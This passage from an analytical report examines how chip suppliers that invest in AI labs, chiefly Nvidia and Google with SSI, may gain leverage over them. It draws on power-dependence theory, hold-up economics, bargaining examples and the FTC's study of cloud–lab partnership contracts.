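When Barr spoke, the public argument about circular spending had been going on for more than a year. It grew much louder in September 2025, when Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies had signed a letter of intent to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI would have received the money gradually, and only as it brought each gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware into use. According to NeoFeed, the plan was for ten instalments of $10 billion.

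Commentators criticised the plan at once. A month later, Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article warning of an AI bust mentioned such deals.

The two companies never completed the agreement. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that they had still not signed it and that Nvidia had warned shareholders in a filing that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that the plan had stalled after people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. Days later, according to Fortune (2026), Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time".

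Nvidia and OpenAI then dropped the plan, and Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead, as eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) describes. OpenAI was seeking more than $100 billion from all investors in the same round. Buying shares is a looser arrangement than paying by the gigawatt, but OpenAI still needs the chips, and Capacity reported that much of the new money would probably go on Nvidia's hardware.

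Some press accounts had treated the original plan as a firm promise. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers* that Nvidia had committed to investing $10 billion a year in OpenAI for a decade. The outcome is a reason to be cautious about other announced deals, including SSI's.

### Critics of circular deals and Nvidia's reply

Critics of these deals worry that suppliers are paying for part of the demand they report, so investors may mistake a chip company's rising sales for proof that people want AI products. Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?* cites a central bank analysis which found that 55.2 per cent of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. It adds that trouble at one company could spread quickly to others because Nvidia invests in, supplies and finances so many of them.

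Huang rejected the term "circular financing". According to Al Jazeera's *البائع يمول زبائنه.. صفقات إنفيديا ترسم ملامح سوق الذكاء الاصطناعي وتثير مخاوف*, he said Nvidia provides only a small part of the money its customers raise, and invests to get AI infrastructure built faster, not to create artificial demand.

The totals partly support him. The roughly $100 billion that Barr mentioned combines several companies' investments over several years, while Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue in a single quarter. Purchases funded by suppliers' equity investments can therefore explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales. His reply is less convincing for individual labs. Nvidia's $30 billion could be nearly 30 per cent of OpenAI's funding round, and its share of SSI's known funding is larger. Without Nvidia, SSI could hardly have planned such a large increase in compute so soon.

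### The comparison with telecom vendor financing

In vendor financing, a supplier lends its customers the money to buy its products. Makers of telephone and internet equipment did this on a large scale in the late 1990s. The supplier reports a sale immediately but gets its money back only if the customer repays the loan, so it can lose heavily when many customers fail at once. Jacobs cites Lucent Technologies, a telecom supplier that collapsed after using vendor financing to increase its sales.

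Nvidia wrote in a leaked memo, quoted by Jacobs, that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". James Anderson, a prominent technology investor, told The Guardian that Nvidia's OpenAI deal was not quite like what many telecom suppliers did around 2000, but that it had "certain rhymes".

Nvidia has mostly invested by buying shares, and a lab does not have to repay that money as it would a loan. Mint's *Nvidia’s $750 billion circular financing loop* quotes Viram Shah, who runs the investment firm Vested Finance, as saying that Nvidia loses only its investment if it buys a stake in a company that fails. He said Nvidia may also have to pay a customer's debts if it guarantees the customer's loan.

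Nvidia has since moved closer to the telecom companies' position. When Shah spoke, its filings showed about $3.5 billion in guarantees, and it was discussing up to $250 billion more to help OpenAI rent compute. After reports of those talks, Al Jazeera noted, the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default had its largest one-day rise since trading in that insurance began. Liu and Mishra put the guarantee at up to $105 billion, for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. That is far less than the $250 billion discussed in July but about thirty times Nvidia's earlier total. On a smaller scale, Google has guaranteed data centre leases for Anthropic, which helped Anthropic obtain about $35 billion of financing.

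The Federal Reserve examined these arrangements in its November 2026 report on financial stability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, had more than $3 trillion in future leases, contract commitments and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. The total is a maximum, and the Fed cautioned that it is not directly comparable with debt. According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, the Fed saw an advantage in circular financing because the largest companies could absorb losses that would otherwise spread through the financial system. But those companies could lose much more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

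There is no public sign that Nvidia has guaranteed any debt or rent for SSI. If it has only bought shares, it can lose no more than it paid for them.

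## What decides how much leverage a supplier has

How much leverage a supplier has over a lab depends on how badly each side needs the other and how easily each could find a replacement. Nvidia would lose only a few days' revenue if SSI failed, while SSI would have to find new chips and another very large investor if Nvidia stopped dealing with it. Nvidia could therefore probably get SSI to do some things the lab would rather not do.

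### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling people or groups powerful in general, because someone who dominates one person may have to obey another. Nvidia, for example, matters a great deal to a small lab and much less to Google, which designs its own chips.

Emerson set the power of A over B equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for the cost of doing so. He gave no formula for combining the two factors and considered that a question for research.

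Richard Emerson defined power as the resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. A supplier might therefore influence a lab for years without making a demand, if the lab's managers avoid plans they expect it to dislike. Outsiders can't tell from friendly relations whether a supplier has this kind of influence, because a supplier that wanted nothing from the lab would look the same.

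Emerson also described how a weaker party may change its values to make giving in less painful. A lab might persuade itself that its supplier's chips were the right choice all along, and outsiders could hardly tell this from an honest change of mind.

Under Emerson's definition, a dependent lab can improve its position in four ways. It can choose research that needs fewer chips, find other suppliers, or join forces with other buyers, though joining forces would achieve little while chips are scarce. It can also make itself more useful to the supplier, as SSI may have done by agreeing to advise Nvidia on future hardware. SSI's plan to use ten times as much compute makes it more dependent, because only a few companies can supply that much.

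Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. The online notes *Resource Dependence Theory* summarise their premise that organisations need resources that others control, and that this can affect how they behave. By this reasoning, a supplier can affect what a lab's board decides without having a vote on it.

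### Hold-up

Dependence can grow after two companies sign a contract. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Economists call the remaining $3,000 a quasi-rent, the extra amount the press earns by staying where it is.

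A second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press. Once the owner has installed it, the first publisher can therefore break the agreement and push the price down almost to $3,500, costing the owner nearly $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher nearby, the owner could lose the whole $3,000. Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that cannot quickly find another press would lose heavily if it missed an edition, so the owner can demand more money by threatening not to print. Klein and colleagues pointed out that this threat can work even when the contract is clear and a court would enforce it, because the newspaper cannot wait for a ruling.

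The economist Oliver Williamson described in work from 1971 and 1975 how each side of a deal can take advantage of the other when few alternative partners remain. A lab may have several possible suppliers before it signs a contract, but once it has written its software for one supplier's chips, switching to any other may take months of work.

Delay hurts some buyers more than others. Klein and colleagues observed that newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not, and suggested that this was partly because a book's printing can be delayed. A lab with paying customers is more like a newspaper, because its users would notice an interruption at once. SSI has no customers, so it might tolerate losing a few weeks better than OpenAI could. But it would still have to pay its staff, and competitors might overtake it.

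Companies can protect themselves with long contracts, but no contract covers everything that might happen. They also rely on the supplier's need to keep a good reputation, since a supplier that cheats one customer may lose others. Nvidia and Google both want to sell to many labs, so they have good reason to behave well. Reputation offers less protection when contracts are secret, because other labs may never learn that a supplier pressured one of its customers.

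### A bargaining example

Suppose a year of compute is worth $1 billion to a lab, and the supplier could sell the same compute to another customer for $400 million. The lab has no other supplier, so its outside option, what it would have without a deal, is worth $0. A deal makes the two sides better off by $1 billion − $400 million = $600 million in total. If they split this equally, the lab keeps $300 million and pays $700 million.

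More generally:

**what the lab keeps = L + (V − S − L) ÷ 2**

V is the value of the compute to the lab, S is what the supplier could get from another customer, and L is the lab's outside option.

If a rival offered equally good compute for 5, the lab would be left with 10 − 5 = 5, minus the cost of switching.

| Cost of switching to the rival | Lab's outside option | Lab keeps | Lab pays its supplier |
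|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The lab stays with its supplier in all three cases, but the rival's offer can still save it up to 2.5. OpenAI's estimated saving on Nvidia hardware before it had installed any TPUs would be a real example.

In a hold-up, the lab would move up the table as its switching cost rose. Suppose switching would cost the lab 2 when it signs its contract, but 5 after it spends a year adapting its software to the supplier's chips. At renewal, the supplier can ask for 7 instead of 5.5, or leave the price alone and ask for something else that costs the lab up to 1.5, such as a look at its research or a promise to keep using the same chips.

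A shortage of chips helps the supplier. If other customers would pay 7 instead of 4, a lab with no outside option keeps only 1.5 and pays 8.5. The rival would probably raise its price too, so a lab that could buy from it would have a weaker outside option.

The equal split is an assumption, and the lab's cash can shift it. A lab with two months of cash may have to accept a bad offer that a lab with two years of cash could refuse while it waits for a better one. Owning part of the lab should also give the supplier slightly less reason to push for harsh terms. A supplier with a tenth of the shares loses roughly a tenth of whatever it takes from the lab, because its shares fall in value, but it keeps the rest.

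A lab's outside option depends mainly on the number of rival suppliers, its cash, its revenue and how portable its code is. More rival suppliers mean lower prices elsewhere. Cash lets the lab pay those prices, sometimes in advance. According to the FTC, one developer said in late 2023 that it was "literally not possible" to get AI servers without an existing contract or prepayment. Revenue brings in more cash each month and makes it easier to borrow. Portable code, which runs on different chips with few changes, makes switching cheaper.

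A lab that loses a supplier that is also an investor could lose compute and funding together. FTC staff thought labs might accept longer spending commitments than they otherwise would because cloud providers package those commitments with investment and computing resources.

### What it costs to change chips

Researchers usually write training code in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and other software translates it into instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia's GPUs this software is mostly CUDA, which works only with Nvidia chips, and on TPUs it is Google's XLA. Ordinary code may need only modest changes to move between them.

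The code that is hardest to move to a new type of chip is usually the code that engineers have worked on most. A lab writes its own small programs, called kernels, to speed up the calculations it repeats most often, and it has to rewrite them for a new type of chip. A lab with unusual research ideas may need more of its own kernels than one that uses standard methods.

A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many and plan how they exchange results. TPUs and GPUs differ in memory and in the connections between chips, so a plan that works well on one may leave the other waiting for data. The engineers then have to check that training still gives the same results, because small differences in rounding can add up over a long run. They may also have to re-tune settings such as how much text the model processes before each update to its weights.

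A lab that changes supplier pays for wasted compute as well as engineers' salaries. Patel and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that Nvidia's GPUs achieve about 30 per cent of their theoretical peak speed in training. If a lab's code reached only 20 per cent at first after a move, the lab would get a third less work for the same rent. With a compute bill of $80 million a month, it would waste about $27 million a month until its engineers fixed the problem.

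Moving to TPUs may be harder for a small lab. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's own engineers have excellent tools that outside customers cannot use. Anthropic has managed well, partly because it employs former Google specialists. Moving from TPUs to GPUs should be easier, since Nvidia's customers can choose from many free software tools that others have already tested.

Changing cloud companies can add to the cost. A lab that uses GPUs can often move to another cloud and keep most of its code, while a lab that switches from TPUs to GPUs has to change its code even if it stays with Google. Cloud companies may charge egress fees for moving data out of their systems. FTC staff thought these fees could matter to labs because labs store so much data.

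The contract can also make leaving expensive. A lab that leaves before it has spent what it promised may have to pay for chips it no longer uses while it rents new ones. Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon reportedly ran for five years. Some partnerships also restricted the lab's use of other clouds, and FTC staff warned that such restrictions could prevent a lab from switching even after the partnership ended.

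FTC staff also tried to estimate how long a move takes. Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI required the lab to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In December 2020, 17 months later, an OpenAI engineer changed some of the lab's public code and labelled the change "move to azure", so the staff concluded that OpenAI was still moving. This is weak evidence, because the code belonged to GPT-2, an old model, and OpenAI may have moved its important work much earlier.

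### Why it matters that a lab has no revenue

The option of switching to another supplier gives a lab little leverage if the lab cannot afford to switch. A lab without revenue has no income to cover the cost and little collateral for a bank loan, since it may rent its chips and its unfinished research could be almost worthless without the people who understand it. It therefore has to keep raising money from investors and negotiate with them again in each funding round.

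Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, studied a founder with no money and a rich investor. The contract between the two is incomplete. It cannot specify in advance what to do in every situation, so it has to specify who will decide. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of finishing the project.

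Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, described a project owned 10 per cent by its founder and 90 per cent by an investor. Continuing the project would lose $80 but would be worth $100 to the founder personally, so the two together would gain $20. An investor in control would still close the project to avoid its $72 share of the loss.

A founder with cash could pay the investor between $72 and $92 to keep the project going, and both would gain, because continuing is worth $92 to the founder ($100 minus 10 per cent of the loss). A founder without cash cannot make that offer, so a founder may benefit from keeping a cash reserve to win the investor over later, as Bolton (2014) noted in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*.

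SSI's wish to avoid selling a product before it has built superintelligence could count as a private benefit in this sense, because the founders may value waiting for reasons unrelated to profit. If investors ever had enough control to demand a product, SSI would have no income to offer them in return for waiting. No public document shows that investors have such control.

Aghion and Bolton concluded that control should sometimes depend on how the project is going. Ordinary debt works like this, because the borrower stays in charge until it fails to pay. A lab that sells shares to raise money can agree to similar terms. Hart described a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors took full control when a company did badly, and founders kept or gained more control as it did better. Some contracts transferred control when earnings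 or net worth fell below a set level. A lab without revenue has no useful earnings figure, so its investors would have to use something else, such as remaining cash or a research target.

A later comment, also called *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, found that the theory's main result about shifting control holds only under an extra condition. Bolton himself called the idea of private benefits somewhat vague. These models also leave out the danger that an investor with full control can hold up a company that is doing well, as happens in a model by Yerramilli (2011).

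A supplier-investor also differs from the investor in Aghion and Bolton's model because it earns money from the lab's spending. Suppose that continuing a project would lose $200, all of it spent on the supplier's chips. A venture fund with 15 per cent of the lab would save $30 if the project closed. A chip company with the same stake would also save $30, but it would give up $150 of profit on the chips at a 75 per cent margin, unless it could sell them to someone else. The chip company may therefore support a research project for longer than a venture fund would, which helps founders who want to continue.

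### When a supplier refuses to invest again

If a supplier that has seen a lab's research refuses to invest in the next round, other investors will wonder what it knows. Rajan (1992), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, argued that a bank that knows a company well gains bargaining power over the company's profits once projects have begun. Rajan wrote about loans, but a well-informed shareholder could gain a similar advantage.

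Suppose other investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab's research is good. They expect the supplier to invest again 90 per cent of the time if the research is good and 30 per cent of the time if it is bad. If the supplier refuses, they should lower their estimate to 12.5 per cent. The lab may then struggle to raise money from anyone, even if its research is good.

The effect is smaller when the supplier might have had another reason to refuse. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that it cannot invest because of its own financial problems, its refusal lowers the estimate only to about 39 per cent. Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, found a similar pattern in American corporate loans from 2004 to 2010. Companies that had lost their lender found a new one more easily if the financial crisis had hit the old lender hard. Darmouni cautioned that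 the pattern alone does not prove private information was the cause.

Nvidia saw SSI's research before it invested in 2026, so its refusal to invest again could do SSI a lot of harm. That gives SSI a reason to keep Nvidia satisfied even if Nvidia never threatens to leave. But refusing would probably also lower the value of Nvidia's existing shares in SSI. And if SSI had just moved back to TPUs, other investors might guess that Nvidia had refused for commercial reasons and pay less attention to the refusal.

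### What helps the lab

Suppliers also need some labs, because few people know how to build the most advanced models. A founder such as Sutskever could leave or start another company. If a supplier pushed him out, it would still own its shares in SSI, but they might be worth much less. This protects the lab, but the protection depends heavily on a few people and could weaken if their research disappoints investors.

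Google and Nvidia both want well-known labs to use their chips. FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. The Decoder described the SSI investment as helping Nvidia fend off Google. A lab that both companies want can ask each of them for better terms.

The largest labs gain the most from this competition. SSI cannot offer nearly as much business as Anthropic did with its order for a million TPUs. Google has also had trouble installing TPUs as quickly as it wants. Patel and colleagues blamed a lack of electricity and the time Google takes to sign contracts with new data centre companies, which can be up to three years. A lab gains little leverage from a rival supplier that cannot deliver soon, even if the rival's chips are good.

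Independent GPU clouds mainly give a lab more choice about where it rents chips. Patel and colleagues list seven that Nvidia has invested in, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, and argue that these companies have good reason to avoid rival chips. A lab can turn to one of them after a dispute with Google, but they would be less help in a dispute with Nvidia, because they rent out Nvidia's chips and may not want to upset it.

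Venture funds can reduce a lab's dependence on its suppliers' money. They paid for much of SSI's early work and do not mind whose chips it uses, but they usually have no chips to offer. FTC staff quoted a 2023 internal document in which a cloud provider said it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods and were unable to commit to long-term deals.

### SSI's change of chips

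SSI had mainly used TPUs for its research, but in 2026 it made Nvidia's newest system the basis of its expansion. This may suggest that labs can switch suppliers, though SSI probably had less to move than most because it had about 50 employees, no customers and only two years' worth of code.

A large expansion also makes the cost of leaving an old supplier smaller relative to a lab's spending. For example, a lab that spends $80 million a month on TPUs and has a year left on its contract would owe $960 million if it left immediately. If it increased its compute tenfold at the same unit price, it would spend $800 million a month, so paying off the old contract would cost about as much as five weeks of the new spending. SSI's actual contract with Google may be very different.

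The deal may also be evidence that money and scarce chips determine which platform a lab uses, since Nvidia offered SSI both. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SSI might sign another TPU deal with Google. Eight months later, SSI announced that it would expand on Nvidia's hardware instead.

The timing does not prove that Nvidia's money changed SSI's mind. SSI may have decided that GPUs suited its research better, or Google may have been unable to supply enough TPUs. Ineffable Intelligence also chose Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, through Google Cloud, and did not mention any investment by Nvidia in its announcement. None of the companies has disclosed what Google offered SSI or whether Nvidia would have supplied the same machines without buying shares.

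Both readings could be correct, because SSI's bargaining position may have been stronger before the deal than it is now. In July 2026 it could still choose between two suppliers that wanted its business. As its engineers adapt their code to Vera Rubin, returning to TPUs will become harder, although moving between clouds that rent out Nvidia's chips should become easier. SSI could keep some work running on TPUs so it can still switch, but this would take engineers away from research.

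SSI's next funding round may show how much leverage Nvidia has gained. If the lab grows as planned, it could need another large investment within a year or two. Nvidia would then be its main chip supplier and, unless SSI has given others similar access, the outside investor that knows most about its research.

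## The rights and information that supplier-investors obtain

A supplier that invests in a lab can negotiate contract rights as well as shares. These rights may let its executives comment on the lab's plans, give its engineers access to the lab's research, or stop the lab from working with other suppliers. Companies rarely publish such contracts. The best public source is the FTC's study of three partnerships between cloud providers and AI labs. The FTC required the companies to hand over contracts and internal documents for the study.

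### How the FTC studied the contracts

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order a company to answer questions about its business, even when the agency is not enforcing a law against it. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It chose to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic because press reports indicated they were the largest of their kind.

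The orders asked for side letters and term sheets as well as the main agreements. Each company had to explain its strategic reasons for the deal and document its influence over its partner, including any role in launching products, setting prices or hiring staff. It also had to list the dates of regular meetings and who attended. The companies sent material until September 2024. In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish a report, according to the FTC's press release.

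FTC staff removed names and many details to protect trade secrets, so they describe most findings as true of "at least one" partnership or of "multiple" partnerships. They studied only three, so "multiple" means two or three, and "at least one" could mean one, two or three. The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law, and they warned that other partnerships might have different terms.

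### A say in the lab's decisions

At least one partnership let the provider's senior executives consult with or advise the lab. The lab doesn't have to follow their advice, but the provider learns about its plans and can object before the lab commits to them. At least one partnership also gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. If a lab had to tell its provider before accepting a competitor's money, for example, the provider would have time to make a better offer.

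FTC staff found that companies had used these rights to different extents, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a lab's daily work. The published report doesn't show which provider had which right.

A provider can also seek a director's seat on the lab's board, which approves budgets and major changes, or an observer's seat, which lets it attend meetings without voting. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, but a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI. Earlier, one person had served on both companies' boards for more than three years.

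Amazon and Google reportedly own non-voting shares in Anthropic, so any influence they have must come from contracts or from Anthropic's need for their money and chips. The FTC found that some of the five companies had recognised that a provider might buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive to the idea.

### Exclusivity, parity and a share of sales

An exclusivity clause requires a lab to deal with only one supplier for a particular purpose. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies confirmed the arrangement in 2023. Multiple partnerships restricted each lab's dealings with other cloud providers or companies, though the FTC did not publish the exact terms.

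In exchange, Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and labs received discounts on compute, some of them much larger than certain discounts that providers advertised to the public. FTC staff could not tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices.

Parity means that the provider's customers get the lab's models on terms as good as those the lab's own customers get. According to one provider's internal document, its "core ask" was simultaneous release of new models and updates. It also sought equal features, prices and marketing, and equal pay for the sales staff who sold the models.

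In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its direct customers. The first restriction could cause a provider to delay a launch unintentionally. If its engineers needed another three weeks to prepare their servers, the lab might have to wait.

At least two of the three partnerships gave the provider a share of revenue, and press reports suggested that all three did. The labs could generally also sell their models through the provider's cloud, where many business customers already bought other services.

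### Access to research and engineers

Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the lab's core technology, such as its models, training methods or source code. In some, the provider could also test or sell this technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, his company would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

This access was useful to the providers because all three were developing their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and another document listed insights into pretraining methods among the things the partners might share. At least one provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The FTC's blog post quotes a provider that expected to "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models by working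 with a lab.

The labs could lose an advantage by sharing information with their suppliers. One of the five companies described a risk that providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research, and one provider noted that its partner saw it as a competitive threat.

At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, so an engineer might spend most of the working week on a team at the other company. One of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. An engineer who has helped with a training run knows which attempts failed and why, information that may be missing from a finished model or a set of files.

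### Sales figures, spending plans and chips

At least one provider could see how many customers used the lab's own service and viewed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. According to FTC staff, a provider could use such figures to see which of the lab's products were most in demand and adjust its own products accordingly.

A provider also learns what a lab will need in future. One provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Cloud companies decide where to build data centres and what equipment to put in them long before customers arrive. A provider that knows a leading lab's plans could avoid some expensive mistakes, even if it never uses the lab's models.

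The partnerships also included joint work on chips. Multiple providers said that the labs test their chips and give feedback, which the providers can use to improve the next version. At least one participant estimated that the joint work had improved the performance of the provider's chips relative to their price. Anthropic has said publicly that it works closely with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

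At least one of the three providers wanted to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. A provider with that aim cares which hardware the lab chooses long before the lab has anything to sell.

### What the commissioners disagreed about

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the study, said it shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and reveal sensitive information that undermines fair competition. Her staff more cautiously presented lock-in and the misuse of information as possibilities to watch, and said they had not analysed the effect on competition.

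Two commissioners thought the staff should have left out even those possibilities. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the report because the company documents added valuable information. But he objected to Section 5, where the staff discussed what might happen next. He pointed out that the FTC had finished the study within a year and had examined only three partnerships. He wrote that readers should skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

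In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed with him about Section 5. She also suggested that later research examine whether contracts between these companies might require them to change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech, but she gave no example of such a contract.

Their objections apply to the staff's predictions. Neither commissioner disputed the description of the contracts in Section 4. But a reader who followed Ferguson's advice would miss some useful evidence in Section 5, including the remarks about cloning and competitive threats, which came from the companies' own documents.

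Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* noted in January 2025 that Ferguson and Holyoak would soon be in the commission's majority. The FTC's website now lists Ferguson as chairman and Holyoak as a former commissioner.

### Which rights matter before a lab has a product

The study did not cover SSI, which did not exist when the FTC sent its orders, or Nvidia, which did not receive one. It covered Alphabet, SSI's other reported supplier-investor, only for its partnership with Anthropic.

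Anthropic and OpenAI both had products and customers. Some of the rights their providers obtained would have had no immediate value at a lab with nothing to sell, as the table shows.

| Right or information | Partnerships in the FTC study | Needs a product? | Have Nvidia and SSI announced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of model releases | At least one | Yes | No |
| Share of the lab's revenue | Two or three | Yes | No |
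| Selling the lab's models through the provider | Apparently all three | Yes | No |
| Customer and sales figures | At least one | Yes | No |
| Consultation with the provider's executives | At least one | No | No |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one | No | No |
| Observer on the board | Microsoft and OpenAI, until July 2024 | No | No |
| Restrictions on dealing with other companies | Two or three | No | No |
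| Access to research or models | Two or three | No | Yes, for research, before the deal |
| Exchange of engineers | At least one | No | No |
| Joint work on chips | Two or three | No | Yes, in general terms |

A lab can grant rights from the first group before it has a product. If a lab promised parity in 2026 and released its first model in 2029, the promise would not burden the lab until 2029, when it might delay the launch. Founders who need chips immediately may not bargain hard over such a right. There is no public evidence that SSI has made such a promise.

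Financial information doesn't clearly belong to either group. A lab without revenue has no sales figures to share, but its cash balance and monthly spending may be more useful to a supplier than sales figures would be. They show how soon the lab must raise more money, which the supplier can take into account when the two companies negotiate the next investment or the price of chips.

A cloud provider can learn some things about a customer without any special right to information. It has to measure the customer's usage to bill for it, so Google presumably knows how many TPUs SSI rents and how busy they are. A sudden increase in usage could suggest that SSI has begun a large training run. Nvidia would not necessarily see that increase if SSI bought Nvidia machines or rented them from another company.

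Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Nvidia have announced that Nvidia saw SSI's research before their partnership began, and that the companies will work together on Nvidia's present and future hardware. These terms partly resemble rights in the second group. However, at least some of the providers in the FTC study had access to technology throughout the partnership, while the announcement mentions only Nvidia's earlier access.

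Nvidia would also use the research differently from Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which could put a lab's methods into models that compete with the lab's own. Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware, so it may be more interested in which calculations future models will need. Alphabet trains Gemini, so a lab would have more reason to worry about showing research to it than to Nvidia.

The labs in the FTC study could also gain customers through their providers. SSI cannot yet use that benefit, so it would mostly get money, chips and technical help from a supplier. Apart from shares and future orders, it can mostly offer knowledge in return. A supplier may therefore ask a lab without revenue for more access to its research than it would ask of a lab that could offer a share of sales.

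### Earlier research on corporate investors

Researchers have studied similar bargains between start-ups and established companies for decades. They use the term corporate venture capital for an established company's investment in a start-up. The start-up may need something that only a large company can provide, but it risks misappropriation, which means that the investor uses the start-up's technology for its own purposes or steers the start-up's work in its own favour.

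In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) examined 701 American technology start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1979 and 1995. They followed each start-up's funding rounds until 2003 to see when it took money from an established company as well as, or instead of, a venture fund. They also interviewed founders and investors.

Start-ups were more likely to accept a corporate investor when they needed a lot of money or access to manufacturing. They were also more likely to accept one when they could protect their ideas, either by keeping valuable knowledge secret with the help of trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, or by waiting until a later funding round. By then, the technology is usually part of a finished product and is harder to copy or redirect, and earlier investors may help the founders resist pressure.

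SSI needs compute much as those start-ups needed factories. Like them, it relied on secrecy, although it has now shown Nvidia some of its research. It took Nvidia's money before it had a product, so its timing protected it less. But it had already raised money from venture firms, and those firms may help it resist a supplier's demands.

Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, studied 1,646 young companies that raised money in the 1990s. Where the law protected inventions poorly, a start-up and a corporation were less likely to become partners if the start-up's invention targeted the corporation's own industry. Some deals that might have helped both sides therefore never happened. *Swimming with sharks in Europe* later repeated the research in the European venture capital market, where the legal protections are different.

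By this reasoning, a lab that cannot easily protect its discoveries should be more reluctant to take money from Alphabet than from Nvidia, because the lab would compete with Alphabet's Gemini. This is only a tendency, so Alphabet's reported stake in SSI does not disprove it. SSI may have told Alphabet very little about its research, or it may have wanted TPUs badly enough to accept the risk.

A start-up's other relationships can also protect it. Benjamin Hallen, Riitta Katila and Jeff Rosenberger found that such "social defences" may replace legal protection or good timing when those are weak (summarised in Battistini, 2015, *Social defences technology ventures and funding partners*). SSI's venture investors include some of the best-known firms in technology, and Nvidia might hesitate to mistreat SSI if those firms could warn other founders.

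Corporate investors often want information more than a financial return. Ma (2016), in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, found that companies typically start venture investing after their own innovation has deteriorated, when outside knowledge is most valuable to them. This pattern fits the provider that used its partnership as a bridge to its own model better than it fits Nvidia, whose sales were growing quickly when it invested in SSI.

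These studies are a limited guide to AI labs. They explain which deals founders accept but do not measure how often investors misuse what they learn. Probably few of the start-ups depended on a corporate investor for anything as expensive as a modern lab's compute.

Directors have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company on whose board they sit. In interviews for *Swimming with Sharks*, corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they often preferred to stay off the board because this duty could conflict with their own company's strategy. If Nvidia has no seat on SSI's board, it may still have plenty of influence, and it may be freer to use it for its own benefit.

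### When a lab adapts without being asked

Some of the corporate investors whom Katila and colleagues interviewed spoke openly about influencing start-ups. One said that investing had given the company leverage in contract negotiations with start-ups and a say in product development. An executive at a chemical company valued being able to steer a start-up toward work that interested the chemical company. Even if a supplier doesn't express its wishes as these investors did, a lab's managers may guess them and act on the guess.

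Suppose a lab is choosing between two research plans. The better one would be worth $20 million more to the lab but uses chips from a rival of its present supplier. The lab's managers think there is a 10 per cent chance that choosing it would annoy the supplier enough to make it skip the next funding round, which would cost the lab $300 million. The expected loss is $30 million, so they choose the other plan. They would do the same at any chance above about 7 per cent.

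In this example, the supplier has not used a right or made a threat, and it may not know that the lab considered the rival's chips. The managers could also be wrong about the supplier, which might have invested again anyway. In that case, the lab has given up $20 million for nothing.

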